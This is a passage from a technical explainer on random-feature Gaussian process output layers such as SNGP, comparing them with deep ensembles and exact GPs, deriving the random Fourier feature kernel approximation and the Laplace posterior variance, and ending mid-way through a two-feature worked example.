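# Random-feature Gaussian process output layers in neural networks and deep ensembles

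## Predictive uncertainty, deep ensembles and Gaussian processes

A random-feature Gaussian process output layer replaces the last layer of a neural network. It gives each prediction a variance that is meant to grow as the input moves away from the training data. The best-known version is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as an alternative to running several networks that requires less computation. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) revised the theory and extended the experiments to larger image collections and genomic sequences. This section explains the layer's purpose by describing how ordinary networks represent uncertainty, what an ensemble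 adds, and what a Gaussian process does differently.

The hidden layers of a neural classifier turn an input x, such as an image, into a list of numbers h(x), called the hidden representation. The output layer then turns h(x) into one raw score per class, called a logit. In an ordinary network the output layer is dense, so the logit of class k is the inner product of h(x) with a learned weight vector βₖ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. The largest probability serves as the network's confidence. Training raises the probability of the correct label on the training examples but does not directly constrain the probabilities for inputs unlike them.

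### Kinds of uncertainty and how to score them

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the labels, and more data of the same kind do not remove it. If half of all readers take a smudged digit for a 1 and the other half take it for a 7, the digit stays ambiguous however large the training set grows. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about the right model, and more data would reduce it. A typical source is a digit in a style of handwriting absent from the training set. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and features chosen. For example, the smudged digit is ambiguous in the current images, but a sharper camera might show which digit it is.

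Epistemic uncertainty matters most for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from outside the training distribution. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a weather chatbot is trained to sort weather questions into a fixed list of intents, but its users may type anything. Researchers distinguish near OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, from far OOD inputs, which do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an image of a house number from the SVHN dataset is far OOD. A photograph from CIFAR-100 is near OOD because it has the same format and some of the dataset's hundred classes, such as pickup truck, closely resemble CIFAR-10 classes.

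Tests of uncertainty mostly rely on a few scores. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. A detector that orders 90% of such pairs correctly has an AUROC of 0.90, and guessing gives 0.5. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence (Liu and colleagues use 15) and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. A bin of 100 predictions made with 90% confidence, 80 of them correct, has a gap of 0.10. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the true label. The value of −ln p is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.61 when p is 0.01.

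A predictor can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, so a detector can have a perfect AUROC with probabilities that are badly wrong. ECE can be zero even for a predictor that ignores its input. For example, a predictor that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 is right a tenth of the time, which matches its confidence. NLL penalizes ignoring an informative input, because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true distribution. The Brier score is also strictly proper. It sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest.

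### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of M networks, called members, that share the same architecture and training data and differ only by chance. In the ensemble that Liu and colleagues built for genomic sequences, for example, each of the five members started from its own random weights and received the training examples in its own random order. These random differences are enough to produce different trained networks because the training loss of a deep network has many minima. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) illustrates this on a two-dimensional toy loss surface, where a single run of gradient descent ends in one minimum and four independent runs end in several distinct ones.

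At prediction time each member computes its own class probabilities, and the ensemble averages them:

p(y | x) = (1/M) · [p₁(y | x) + p₂(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

For regression, the ensemble averages the members' predicted values instead. The spread around the average provides information that a single network lacks. If ten members all give a class the probability 0.5, their average is 0.5 and the variance between them is zero, which suggests that the input is ambiguous. If five members give 0.99 and the other five give 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the variance between them is 0.24. This suggests epistemic uncertainty, meaning that the data are not sufficient to determine the answer.

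Members of a deep ensemble share no weights, so an ensemble of M networks needs M training runs, M sets of weights in memory and M forward passes for every prediction. Extra hardware can run the passes in parallel and shorten the wait, but the amount of computation stays the same. The ten-member ensembles that Liu and colleagues use for images need ten times as much computation and memory for weights as one network.

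Many users have reason to accept the extra computation that a deep ensemble requires. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard of uncertainty estimation in deep learning and attribute their strength to members that occupy different minima. Their rating is a qualitative judgment from a survey, not a new experimental result, and the same survey places several methods that need only one network and one pass in the top tier for OOD detection. An ensemble's average also depends on the quality of its members' predictions, which share a weakness far from the data. A Gaussian process behaves in the opposite way there, which makes the weakness easier to see.

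### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process, or GP, is a probability distribution over functions. The values of the function at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, here with mean zero, and a kernel k(x, x′) fixes the covariance between each pair of values. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel makes the covariance fall with distance:

k(x, x′) = σ² · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

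The kernel amplitude σ² is the variance of the function at any single point before any data are observed. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between function values falls as inputs move apart. Function values are nearly equal at close inputs and nearly independent at inputs many length scales apart.

Suppose N training inputs come with targets y, each equal to the function's value plus normal noise of variance s². Let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs, I the identity matrix, and kₓ the column of N kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. Bayes' rule then gives the function value at x a normal distribution with

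mean m(x) = kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance v(x) = σ² − kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₓ

The training inputs reduce the predictive variance from its prior value σ². Far from all of them, every entry of kₓ approaches zero, so the variance approaches σ² and the mean approaches zero. The variance formula does not contain the targets y, so with the kernel and the noise fixed, the variance at a given x depends only on where the training inputs lie.

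Two training examples are enough to watch this happen. Let inputs be points on a line, with σ² = 1, ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.1, and let the targets be +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2. The kernel value between the two inputs is e⁻², or about 0.135, so K + s²I has 1.1 on its diagonal and 0.135 off it. At x = 3 the kernel values are 0.011 and 0.607, the subtracted term comes to 0.34, and the variance is 0.66. Other inputs follow in the same way:

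| Input x | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a training input) | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 (midway between the two) | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.62 | 0.66 |
| 4 | −0.14 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The mean is zero at both x = 1 and x = 6, so a rule that chose a class by the sign of the mean would be undecided at both. The variance is higher at x = 6, which is far from any example, than at x = 1, which lies between two examples with opposite targets.

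Exact Gaussian processes are difficult to use on large datasets because the number of operations needed to invert the N × N kernel matrix grows in proportion to N³, so doubling the data multiplies the computation by eight. The CLINC collection of chatbot queries, which Liu and colleagues use in one of their experiments, has 150 training sentences for each of 150 services, or 22,500 sentences. Its kernel matrix would have about 506 million entries, and inverting it would take on the order of 10¹³ operations. With class labels, the posterior also no longer has an exact formula. A random-feature layer avoids the large matrix by approximating the kernel with a fixed number of cosine functions.

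Computation aside, a GP with an RBF kernel on raw inputs tends to generalize poorly when the inputs have many dimensions, because the kernel cannot adapt to the structure that makes two images or two sentences alike. Liu and colleagues, like earlier researchers, therefore use a neural network to extract features h(x) and apply the GP to them.

### Distance from the boundary and distance from the data

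With a dense output layer, confidence depends instead on the distance of h(x) from the decision boundary, and the training examples affect it only through the learned weights. For two classes, let z be the difference between their logits, which equals the inner product of h(x) with β₁ − β₂. The probability of class 1 is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the decision boundary is the flat surface of representations where z = 0. The size of z equals the distance of h(x) from that surface times the length of β₁ − β₂. If h(x) moves parallel to the boundary, confidence therefore stays the same, however far h(x) gets from every training example. If h(x) moves directly away from the boundary, confidence rises, from 0.88 at z = 2 to 0.998 at z = 6, which is three times as far from the boundary.

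Averaging over an ensemble does not necessarily fix this. Members have slightly different decision boundaries, so the average is less confident for inputs that fall between them. But an input far from the boundaries can lie on the same side of all of them. If each of ten members gives the same class a probability of at least 0.99 there, the average is also at least 0.99. Members may disagree far from the data, which would make the average less confident, but nothing in their training makes them do so. Liu and colleagues therefore describe ensembling as adding uncertainty mainly near the decision boundary, and not necessarily far from it.

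They demonstrate the failure on two artificial problems in the plane, a comparison that had already appeared in the 2020 paper. In "two ovals" the classes are two nearly flat Gaussian clouds that a straight line separates. In "two moons" they are interlocking crescents, which need a curved boundary. Each class supplies 500 training points, and a further cloud of points, absent from training, stands for OOD inputs. The networks have 12 residual layers (layers that add their output to their input) of 128 units each. The compared methods are:

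- an exact GP on the raw coordinates, fitted by a sampling method because the targets are class labels, which serves as the reference;
- a deep ensemble of 10 networks with dense output layers;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network ten times with random units switched off;
- the same kind of network with a random-feature GP layer (DNN-GP);
- SNGP, which adds a constraint on the hidden weights.

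All of these models classify the test data almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues map their uncertainty by plotting p(1 − p) across the plane, where p is the confidence at each point, rescaled so that it equals 1 at p = 0.5. The exact GP has low uncertainty on the training clouds and high uncertainty everywhere else, including on the OOD cloud. The ensemble of 10 and Monte Carlo dropout have high uncertainty only along the decision boundary and are confident on the OOD cloud. DNN-GP's uncertainty still largely follows the boundary. Only SNGP produces a map like the exact GP's.

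These maps show the confidence of the averaged prediction, not the disagreement among members. The two are related because the variance of the members' probabilities cannot exceed p(1 − p), where p is their average, so the members' probabilities are close together wherever the map is dark. Their logits could still differ widely, since logits of 5 and 50 both give probabilities above 0.99. Measuring the spread of the logits might therefore reveal uncertainty on the OOD cloud that the map does not show, but the experiment does not test this.

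The setting also favors the GP, because straight-line distance is the natural measure of how different two points in the plane are, and the RBF kernel uses that distance. No one can write down such a convenient measure for photographs. The two problems show that a ten-member ensemble with near-perfect accuracy can still be wrongly confident far from all data, but not how often this happens on real inputs.

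### Distance awareness and the minimax argument

Unlike the dense layer, the exact GP is distance aware. Liu and colleagues call a model distance aware if some summary u(x) of its prediction, such as the entropy or the predictive variance, satisfies u(x) = v(d(x)), where d(x) is the average distance from x to the training data under a suitable metric and v is a monotonic function.

The average in this formula does not quite fit the idea behind it. In the two-point example above, every input between 0 and 2 has an average distance of 1 to the training inputs, so a model that met the definition exactly would be equally uncertain at all of them. But the exact GP, which the paper presents as the classic distance-aware model, has a variance of 0.09 at either end and 0.40 in the middle. In practice, "distance-aware" means more loosely that uncertainty rises as an input moves away from the training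 data.

Liu and colleagues justify this with an argument from decision theory. They divide all possible inputs into a training domain and everything outside it. The training data show how labels depend on inputs inside the domain but not outside it, and no assumption links the labels in the two regions, so no model can minimize its expected loss over all inputs. A cautious modeller can still minimize the worst-case expected loss. This is a game in which the modeller first chooses the predicted probabilities, and an opponent, conventionally called nature, then chooses the outside labels that maximize the loss.

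Under the log score, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class, so the worst case occurs when the true class is the one with the lowest predicted probability. With K classes, the lowest probability is at most 1/K because the probabilities sum to 1, so the worst-case loss is at least ln K. Only the uniform prediction, 1/K for every class, achieves that minimum. With three classes, the prediction (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has a worst-case loss of 3.00, compared with 1.10 for the uniform prediction.

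The Brier score gives the same answer. When class j is the true one, the score is 1 − 2pⱼ plus the sum of the squared probabilities. The worst case is again the class with the smallest pⱼ. That pⱼ is at most 1/K and the sum of squares is at least 1/K, so the worst-case loss is at least 1 − 1/K, with equality only for the uniform prediction. In the three-class example, the worst-case loss is 1.72 for the non-uniform prediction and 0.67 for the uniform one. Liu and colleagues state the result for the Bregman scores, a family of scoring rules that includes both.

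Inside the training domain the model keeps the prediction that it has learned. Putting the two parts together gives

p(y | x) = p_in(y | x) · P(in) + (1/K) · P(out)

where p_in is the learned prediction and P(in) and P(out) are the probabilities that the input lies inside or outside the domain. With two classes, a learned probability of 0.9 and a P(in) of 0.7, the formula gives 0.78. Since P(in) appears in the only optimal solution, Liu and colleagues infer that a good model must be able to estimate it, at least implicitly, and that this calls for some notion of distance from the training data. On this ground they call distance awareness a necessary condition for high-quality uncertainty.

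The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nature is adversarial. Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that the uniform prediction is conservative and assumes both hostile labels outside the domain and classes that differ completely in meaning. A cancer model fits this assumption reasonably well, because an unfamiliar case may be a type of cancer that needs an entirely different treatment. The assumption doesn't fit a CIFAR-10 classifier shown a pickup truck, since truck is one of the ten classes and would be a reasonable answer. If truck counts as correct, a uniform prediction over the ten classes has a log loss of 2.30, compared with only 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 for truck. Liu and colleagues accept that a non-uniform prediction makes sense here and exclude such cases from their analysis.

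Those cases are near OOD inputs, so the argument is most persuasive for far OOD inputs. There is also some tension with common practice, since a benchmark that pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 counts the pickup truck as an input to flag, and so rewards uncertainty where the log score might reward the sensible guess. Whether a user wants uncertainty or a guess depends on the task. Liu and colleagues recommend distance from the boundary for finding ambiguous inputs when test inputs come from the training distribution, and distance from the training data for safety-critical uses in which the distribution is likely to shift.

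The formal result assumes that the true domain probability, P(in), is known. Liu and colleagues say the result is meant to show that this probability matters, not to supply a working algorithm. The proof also assumes that the two domains do not overlap, so the optimal prediction for any given input is the learned one if the input is in-domain and the uniform one otherwise. The proof therefore does not cover inputs whose domain is uncertain, which is the situation in deployment.

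The step from P(in) to distance is informal. A density model of the inputs could estimate P(in) without computing a distance to any training example, and so could a classifier trained to separate training inputs from a large collection of other material. Distance awareness is therefore a natural way to approximate the optimal rule, but "necessary" is too strong because other ways are possible.

The definition requires a suitable metric but does not provide one. For sentences, Liu and colleagues intend a distance in meaning rather than in characters. Inserting "not" changes a sentence by one word but reverses its meaning, whereas faint noise over a whole photograph alters every pixel without changing the content. If the variance grew with distance in characters or pixels, it would be high for the noisy photograph and low for the reversed sentence. No one can write down the right metric, so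 a GP on top of a network uses distances between hidden representations instead. These distances are informative only if the hidden layers keep clearly different inputs apart, and ordinary training does little to encourage this when the difference does not help to predict the label.

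## The random-feature layer in place of the last dense layer

In code, a random-feature GP layer looks like two ordinary layers. The first has D units with fixed random weights, and the second is a dense layer with learned weights.

### The forward pass

Let h be a hidden representation of d numbers. Before training starts, the program draws a matrix W with D rows and d columns, whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. It also draws D phases b, independent and uniform between 0 and 2π. For each input, the layer then does the following:

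1. It multiplies W by h, which gives D numbers.
2. It adds the phases b.
3. It takes the cosine of each sum and multiplies it by √(2σ²/D), where σ² is the kernel amplitude. The result is a feature vector φ(h) of length D.
4. For each class k, it takes the inner product of φ(h) with a learned weight vector βₖ, which gives the logit.

In one line,

gₖ(h) = √(2σ²/D) · cos(Wh + b)ᵀ βₖ

For regression there is a single β, and the result is the predicted value.

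Gradient descent trains β and all the hidden layers' weights, since gradients can pass through the cosines, while W and b stay frozen. For the BERT language model that Liu and colleagues train on the CLINC chatbot queries, d is 768, D is 2048 and there are 150 classes. The layer has about 1.6 million frozen numbers in W and 307,200 trained weights, compared with 115,200 trained weights in a dense layer.

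Freezing W fixes the kernel. If training could change W, the first half of the layer would be another hidden layer and could discard any direction of h that does not help predict the labels. Freezing W also makes the output linear in the layer's learned parameters for a given h.

Each cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the length of φ(h) cannot exceed √2·σ, however far h moves. This layer's logit therefore cannot exceed √2·σ times the length of βₖ, whereas a dense layer's logit has no such limit.

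### Why random cosines approximate an RBF kernel

If the entries of β have independent standard normal priors, the outputs at two representations h and h′ have covariance φ(h)ᵀφ(h′). The layer is then a Gaussian process with that inner product as its kernel.

To find the kernel, set σ² to 1 and look at one feature, with row w of W and phase b. A standard identity for the product of two cosines gives

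2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b)

The phase b is uniform over a full circle, so the second term averages to zero. In the first term, w·(h − h′) is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is normal with mean zero and variance ‖h − h′‖². The average cosine of a normal variable with mean zero and variance v is e^(−v/2). Averaging over the D features leaves this expectation unchanged, so

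E[φ(h)ᵀφ(h′)] = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

This is the RBF kernel with length scale 1. Dividing h by ℓ before the first step gives length scale ℓ.

The argument is a special case of Bochner's theorem, which *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states as background to its method. By the theorem, any continuous kernel that depends only on h − h′ is the Fourier transform of a non-negative density over frequencies w. For the RBF kernel, that density is normal. Rahimi and Recht turned the theorem into an algorithm in 2007 by replacing the integral with an average over a finite random sample of frequencies.

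A small example shows how rough the approximation is with few features. Let h = (1, 0) and h′ = (0, 1). Their squared distance is 2, so the true kernel value is e⁻¹, or 0.37. Four made-up draws of w and b give:

| Row w | Phase b | Cosine for h | Cosine for h′ | Twice the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1.0) | 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| (−0.3, 0.8) | 4.0 | −0.85 | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| (1.2, 0.4) | 2.5 | −0.85 | −0.97 | 1.65 |
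| (−0.9, −0.2) | 5.5 | −0.11 | 0.55 | −0.12 |

The average of the last column is 0.38, which is close to 0.37 only by luck. The first two features give −0.003, and the first three give 0.55. The layer's prior variance is also off. It is φ(h)ᵀφ(h) = 0.73 at h and φ(h′)ᵀφ(h′) = 1.13 at h′, while the exact kernel gives 1 at both.

### How the error shrinks with more features

The same identity gives the size of the error. Let r be the distance between h and h′. The first cosine has variance (1 − e^(−r²))²/2, the second has variance 1/2, and the two are uncorrelated. Averaging D independent features divides the total by D:

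variance of the kernel estimate = [1 + (1 − e^(−r²))²] / (2D)

For two representations that are far apart, the standard deviation of the kernel estimate is 1/√D, where D is the number of random features. That is 0.5 for four features, 0.044 for 512, 0.031 for 1024 and 0.022 for 2048. For identical representations it is smaller by a factor of √2. In both cases, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many features.

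An error of 0.03 matters most where the true kernel value is small. The RBF kernel falls to 0.031 at a distance of about 2.6 length scales, so beyond that distance the layer's estimate for a single pair is mostly error. With 1024 features, the estimate therefore distinguishes nearby pairs of inputs from distant ones, but not reliably a distance of three length scales from one of ten.

Mahfoozi and colleagues use a variant without phases that pairs a cosine and a sine of the same frequency. Since cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), each pair gives cos(w·(h − h′)), and the term that depends on the phase disappears. With D features in total, the variance of the kernel estimate becomes (1 − e^(−r²))²/D. The error is still 1/√D for distant representations, but it is zero for identical ones, so the prior variance is exact everywhere.

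### From an N × N matrix to D weights

To see how the random features avoid inverting an N × N matrix, stack the feature vectors of the N training examples into a matrix Φ with N rows and D columns. The kernel matrix K is then ΦΦᵀ, and the vector kₓ of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs is Φφ(x), where φ(x) is short for φ(h(x)). Putting both into the formula for the GP's posterior mean gives

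m(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Φᵀ (ΦΦᵀ + s²I)⁻¹ y = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + s²I)⁻¹ Φᵀ y

where y holds the targets and s² is the noise variance. The two forms are equal because (ΦᵀΦ + s²I)Φᵀ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + s²I). The first form inverts an N × N matrix and the second a D × D matrix.

The second form is Bayesian linear regression with D weights. The expression after φ(x)ᵀ is the weight vector β that minimizes the squared error on the training data plus s²‖β‖². Ordinary training with a penalty on large output weights therefore finds the approximate GP's mean, provided that β has converged for the final hidden representations. Computing the variance requires the full posterior distribution of β, which involves a D × D matrix of the same kind.

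For the CLINC training sentences and 2048 features, ΦᵀΦ has 4.2 million entries, less than a hundredth of the number in the exact kernel matrix. Summing it over the data takes about 10¹¹ multiplications, and inverting it takes fewer. The total work is therefore also about a hundred times smaller than with the exact matrix, and it grows in proportion to N. Mahfoozi and colleagues use the same substitution in a Transformer's attention mechanism, with tokens as the data points, so the computation grows linearly with sequence length.

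The saving makes the model less flexible, because a weighted sum of D fixed cosines has only D degrees of freedom, while an exact GP with an RBF kernel has no such limit. When training examples greatly outnumber features, the variance can become too small even away from the data, a problem known as variance starvation.

### A regression test in one dimension

Liu and colleagues compared the layer with an exact GP and a variational GP on an artificial regression problem from van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021). The variational GP summarizes the training data with a small set of learned points called inducing points. All three models use an RBF kernel. The training inputs form two separate clusters on a line, and the models predict over the whole range from −12 to 12.

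The exact GP behaves as the formulas predict, and its mean returns to zero between the clusters and at both ends of the range. The random-feature GP follows it closely, with some periodic ripples. The variational GP's mean depends on where the inducing points are in the gap and at the ends, and does not return to zero there. Liu and colleagues do not claim to outperform variational GPs in general, and they say a more modern variational method might fix the variational GP's failure to return to zero.

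The ripples come from the cosines. With one feature of frequency w and a one-dimensional input, the kernel estimate repeats every 2π/|w|. A sum of many cosines with unrelated frequencies has no common period, but it does not decay to zero either. Where the true kernel has fallen to zero, the estimate still fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√D, which makes the predicted mean fluctuate too.

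The two-point example from the first section shows roughly how large the approximation error is. Its training targets were +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2, and the exact GP's mean is 1.04 · [k(x, 0) − k(x, 2)], which is zero far from both points. A random-feature approximation with 64 features would typically miss zero by about 0.17 there, and one with 1024 features by about 0.04, which would hardly affect a decision.

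The test supports the claim that the layer approximates a GP when distances in its input are meaningful. However, it covers only one problem, with one-dimensional input, and Liu and colleagues present the results as plots. It provides little evidence about representations with hundreds of dimensions, where the length scale is much harder to choose.

### Length scale and normalization

Liu and colleagues recommend 512 to 2048 features and a length scale of 2.0, and report that performance is not very sensitive to either. The error formula makes this plausible for the number of features, since going from 512 to 2048 only halves an error that is already below 0.05.

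This is more surprising for the length scale. If each of the 768 numbers in a BERT representation varied independently with variance 1, two unrelated representations would have a squared distance of about 1536. With a length scale of 2.0, the kernel value would be e⁻¹⁹², which is effectively zero, so the layer would treat every example as unrelated to every other.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the hidden layers adapt to the kernel during training. The kernel depends only on ‖h − h′‖/ℓ, so multiplying all representations by 10 has the same effect as dividing the length scale by 10. If ℓ is 10 and two examples of different classes are at distance 1, their kernel value is 0.995 and their features are almost identical. Separating the classes would then take very large output weights, which the penalty on β discourages. Gradient descent can instead enlarge the hidden weights to spread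 the representations by a factor of 10, which lowers the kernel value to 0.61.

The compensation is only partial, for several reasons. Training adjusts the scale to fit the labels, and the scale that classifies best may not give a sensible variance far from the data. If the length scale is too short, the layer can fit the training labels by treating each example separately, so the training loss may do little to correct it. Spectral normalization limits how far the hidden weights can stretch distances, and a pretrained network with frozen weights can't adapt at all. Liu and colleagues' finding comes from networks they trained together with the layer, so it doesn't apply to a layer added to a finished network.

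Normalizing h is another way to control the scale. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the d numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every representation the length √d. For BERT this length is 27.7, so with a length scale of 2.0, two representations are within one length scale of each other only if the angle between them is below about 4 degrees. Normalization also removes information about distance, because two representations become identical if one is ten times the other. Liu and colleagues made normalization optional, along with a random projection of h to fewer dimensions, and found that neither had much effect on performance.

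### Other random matrices and other kernels

The rows of W are independent, so some point in similar directions and sample nearly the same information. Orthogonal random features, which Felix Yu and colleagues proposed in 2016, make the rows perpendicular while keeping each row normally distributed. The kernel estimate therefore has the same expected value, and its error tends to be smaller. At most d rows can be perpendicular in d dimensions, so a layer with 1024 features on 768 inputs needs two separate blocks.

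Other kernels, such as the Matérn and arc-cosine kernels that Liu and colleagues give as examples, require only a different distribution for W or a different function in place of the cosine. Drawing the rows of W from a multivariate Student t distribution gives a Matérn kernel, whose functions are less smooth than those of the RBF kernel. Replacing the cosine with a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, gives an arc-cosine kernel. However, this kernel depends on the lengths of h and h′, so its prior variance grows with the length of h. It therefore doesn't meet Liu and colleagues' condition that the kernel of a distance-aware output layer depend only on h − h′.

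The distribution of W can also be learned. Mahfoozi and colleagues draw frequencies from a normal distribution whose mean and variances they train along with the rest of the network. Separate variances give each dimension its own length scale. A non-zero mean m multiplies the RBF kernel by cos(m·(h − h′)). This makes the kernel more flexible, but similarity no longer falls steadily with distance and can rise again.

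### Settings in a public implementation

Defaults differ between implementations, even when the code has the same origin. *Source code for fortuna.model.utils.random_features*, part of Amazon's uncertainty-estimation library AWS Fortuna, is adapted from code in Google's edward2 library, where Liu and colleagues published their code.

| Setting | Liu and colleagues, 2022 | AWS Fortuna, default |
|---|---|---|
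| Number of features | 1024, or 2048 for BERT | 1024 |
| Length scale | 2.0, fixed | 1.0 at the start, then trained |
| Factor on the cosines | √(2σ²/D), with σ² tuned for each task | 1 |
| Normalization of h | optional | off |

The factor on the cosines makes the largest numerical difference. According to the AWS Fortuna documentation, a factor of 1 keeps the layer from changing the learning rate of the hidden layers. With D = 1024 features, √(2/D) is 0.044 and would shrink the gradients reaching the hidden layers in the same proportion. But a factor of 1 is equivalent to a kernel amplitude of D/2, or 512, so the prior variance is about 512 instead of 1. Variances from the two implementations are therefore comparable only after rescaling.

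According to a comment in the same file, multiplying h by √(2/d) remedies the length-scale problem and works better for neural network inputs. For the unrelated BERT representations above, this would reduce the squared distance from 1536 to 4 and give a kernel value of 0.14 at length scale 1. However, the line of code for this scaling is disabled, and the default is the plain standard normal matrix. The random seed is also 0 by default, so unless the user changes it, all members of an ensemble would have the same W and b and differ only in their trained weights.

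### Origins of the layer

The components of the layer are older than SNGP. In 2015, Snoek and colleagues used Bayesian linear regression on the last hidden layer of a network to choose the next experiment in an optimization problem. Their method also gives a variance in closed form, but with h itself as the feature vector, the prior variance is proportional to ‖h‖², so it is zero at h = 0 even if no training example is nearby. The random cosines remove this dependence on distance from the origin.

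A second line of work applied Gaussian processes (GPs) to learned representations. In 2007, Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a network without labels and then used its representation in a GP kernel. Deep kernel learning, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains the network and the GP together. Later versions used inducing points to handle large datasets.

Tran and colleagues found in 2019 that combinations of neural networks and Gaussian processes were often poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues describe the remedy Tran's group used as combining random Fourier features with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs repeated passes through the network. SNGP kept the random features but computed the variance from a formula in a single pass, and added spectral normalization to the hidden layers.

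Researchers still use this form of the layer. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) tests SNGP and other methods on ImageNet and the two CIFAR datasets. The paper proposes a change to a later step, which converts the normal distribution over the logits into class probabilities.

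## Computing the posterior variance and turning it into probabilities

Gradient descent gives the random-feature layer a single estimate of its output weights β, which is enough to compute logits. The posterior variance depends on how far β could move before the fit to the training data became clearly worse. The layer stores this information in one matrix with a row and a column for each random feature.

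### The procedure

Let α be the prior precision, D the number of random features, and φ the feature vector of an input. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Train the hidden layers and β together by gradient descent on the usual loss plus (α/2)‖β‖².
2. Set the D × D precision matrix H to αI.
3. Run the training set through the network once. For each example i, add wᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ to H, where the weight wᵢ depends on the loss.
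4. Invert H once, which gives the covariance matrix Σ of the output weights.
5. For a new input, compute the logit φᵀβₖ of each class and the posterior variance v = φᵀΣφ.
6. Combine the logits and the variance into class probabilities.

Liu and colleagues combine the third step with the last epoch of training, while the network is still changing slightly. They note that, strictly, one should freeze the hidden layers during that epoch and update only β, because H should contain the same features the network computes at prediction time. They found that freezing the layers made no significant difference, most likely because the representations have stabilized by then.

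### The Laplace approximation

The weights wᵢ come from a second-order expansion of the training loss. Let L(β) be the loss in the first step as a function of the output weights, with the hidden layers fixed. If the loss on each example is a negative log-likelihood, Bayes' rule makes the posterior density of β proportional to e^(−L(β)). At the minimum β̂ the gradient is zero, so

L(β) ≈ L(β̂) + ½ (β − β̂)ᵀ H (β − β̂)

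where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at β̂, known as the Hessian. Exponentiating the negative of this gives a normal density with mean β̂ and covariance H⁻¹. Replacing the posterior with this normal distribution is the Laplace approximation.

The logit g = φᵀβ is linear in β, so the second derivative of one example's loss with respect to β is φφᵀ times its second derivative with respect to g. The weight wᵢ is therefore the second derivative of example i's loss with respect to its logit. The penalty on β adds αI to the Hessian.

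For regression with noise variance s², the loss (y − g)²/2s² has curvature 1/s² everywhere, so L is exactly quadratic and the normal posterior is exact. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a doctoral thesis, derives the posterior this way and illustrates it with 500 random Fourier features fitted to a toy dataset of six points. With a length scale of 1, the posterior returns to the prior some distance from the points, while with a length scale of 0.3 it matches the prior except very close to them.

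Liu and colleagues' regression formula sets the noise variance s² to 1, so every example has weight 1. If the noise in the targets has a standard deviation of 0.1, the correct weight is 100, and a layer that uses 1 overstates its variance near the data. The variance of the underlying function is v, and the variance of a new measurement is v + s².

For binary classification with p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), the first derivative of the loss is p − y and the second is p(1 − p). The precision matrix is

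H = αI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the trained network's probability for example i. The weight is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

With K classes there are K weight vectors. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits of classes k and j is pₖ(1 − pₖ) if k = j and −pₖpⱼ otherwise, so the full Hessian has KD rows and KD columns. Liu and colleagues drop the blocks that link different classes and keep one matrix per class:

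Hₖ = αI + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

Dropping those blocks changes the variances. For example, with two classes, a single feature that always equals 1, α = 1, and examples whose weights sum to 9, the full Hessian has 10 on its diagonal and −9 off it. Inverting it gives each logit a variance of 0.53 and the difference between the logits a variance of 0.11. The per-class formula gives 0.10 for each logit and, treating them as independent, 0.20 for the difference. It therefore makes the individual variances too small and the variance of the difference, which determines the probabilities, too large. The individual variances are too small because the formula ignores that the data cannot determine the logits' common level, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

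### A two-feature example

In a small case with two features and α = 1, two training examples have feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0). For regression with unit noise variance, both examples have weight 1. The outer product of (1, 1) with itself has 1 in all four entries, and that of (1, 0) has 1 in the top left entry and 0 elsewhere. Adding both to the identity gives H, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Its determinant is 5, so its inverse Σ has rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6).

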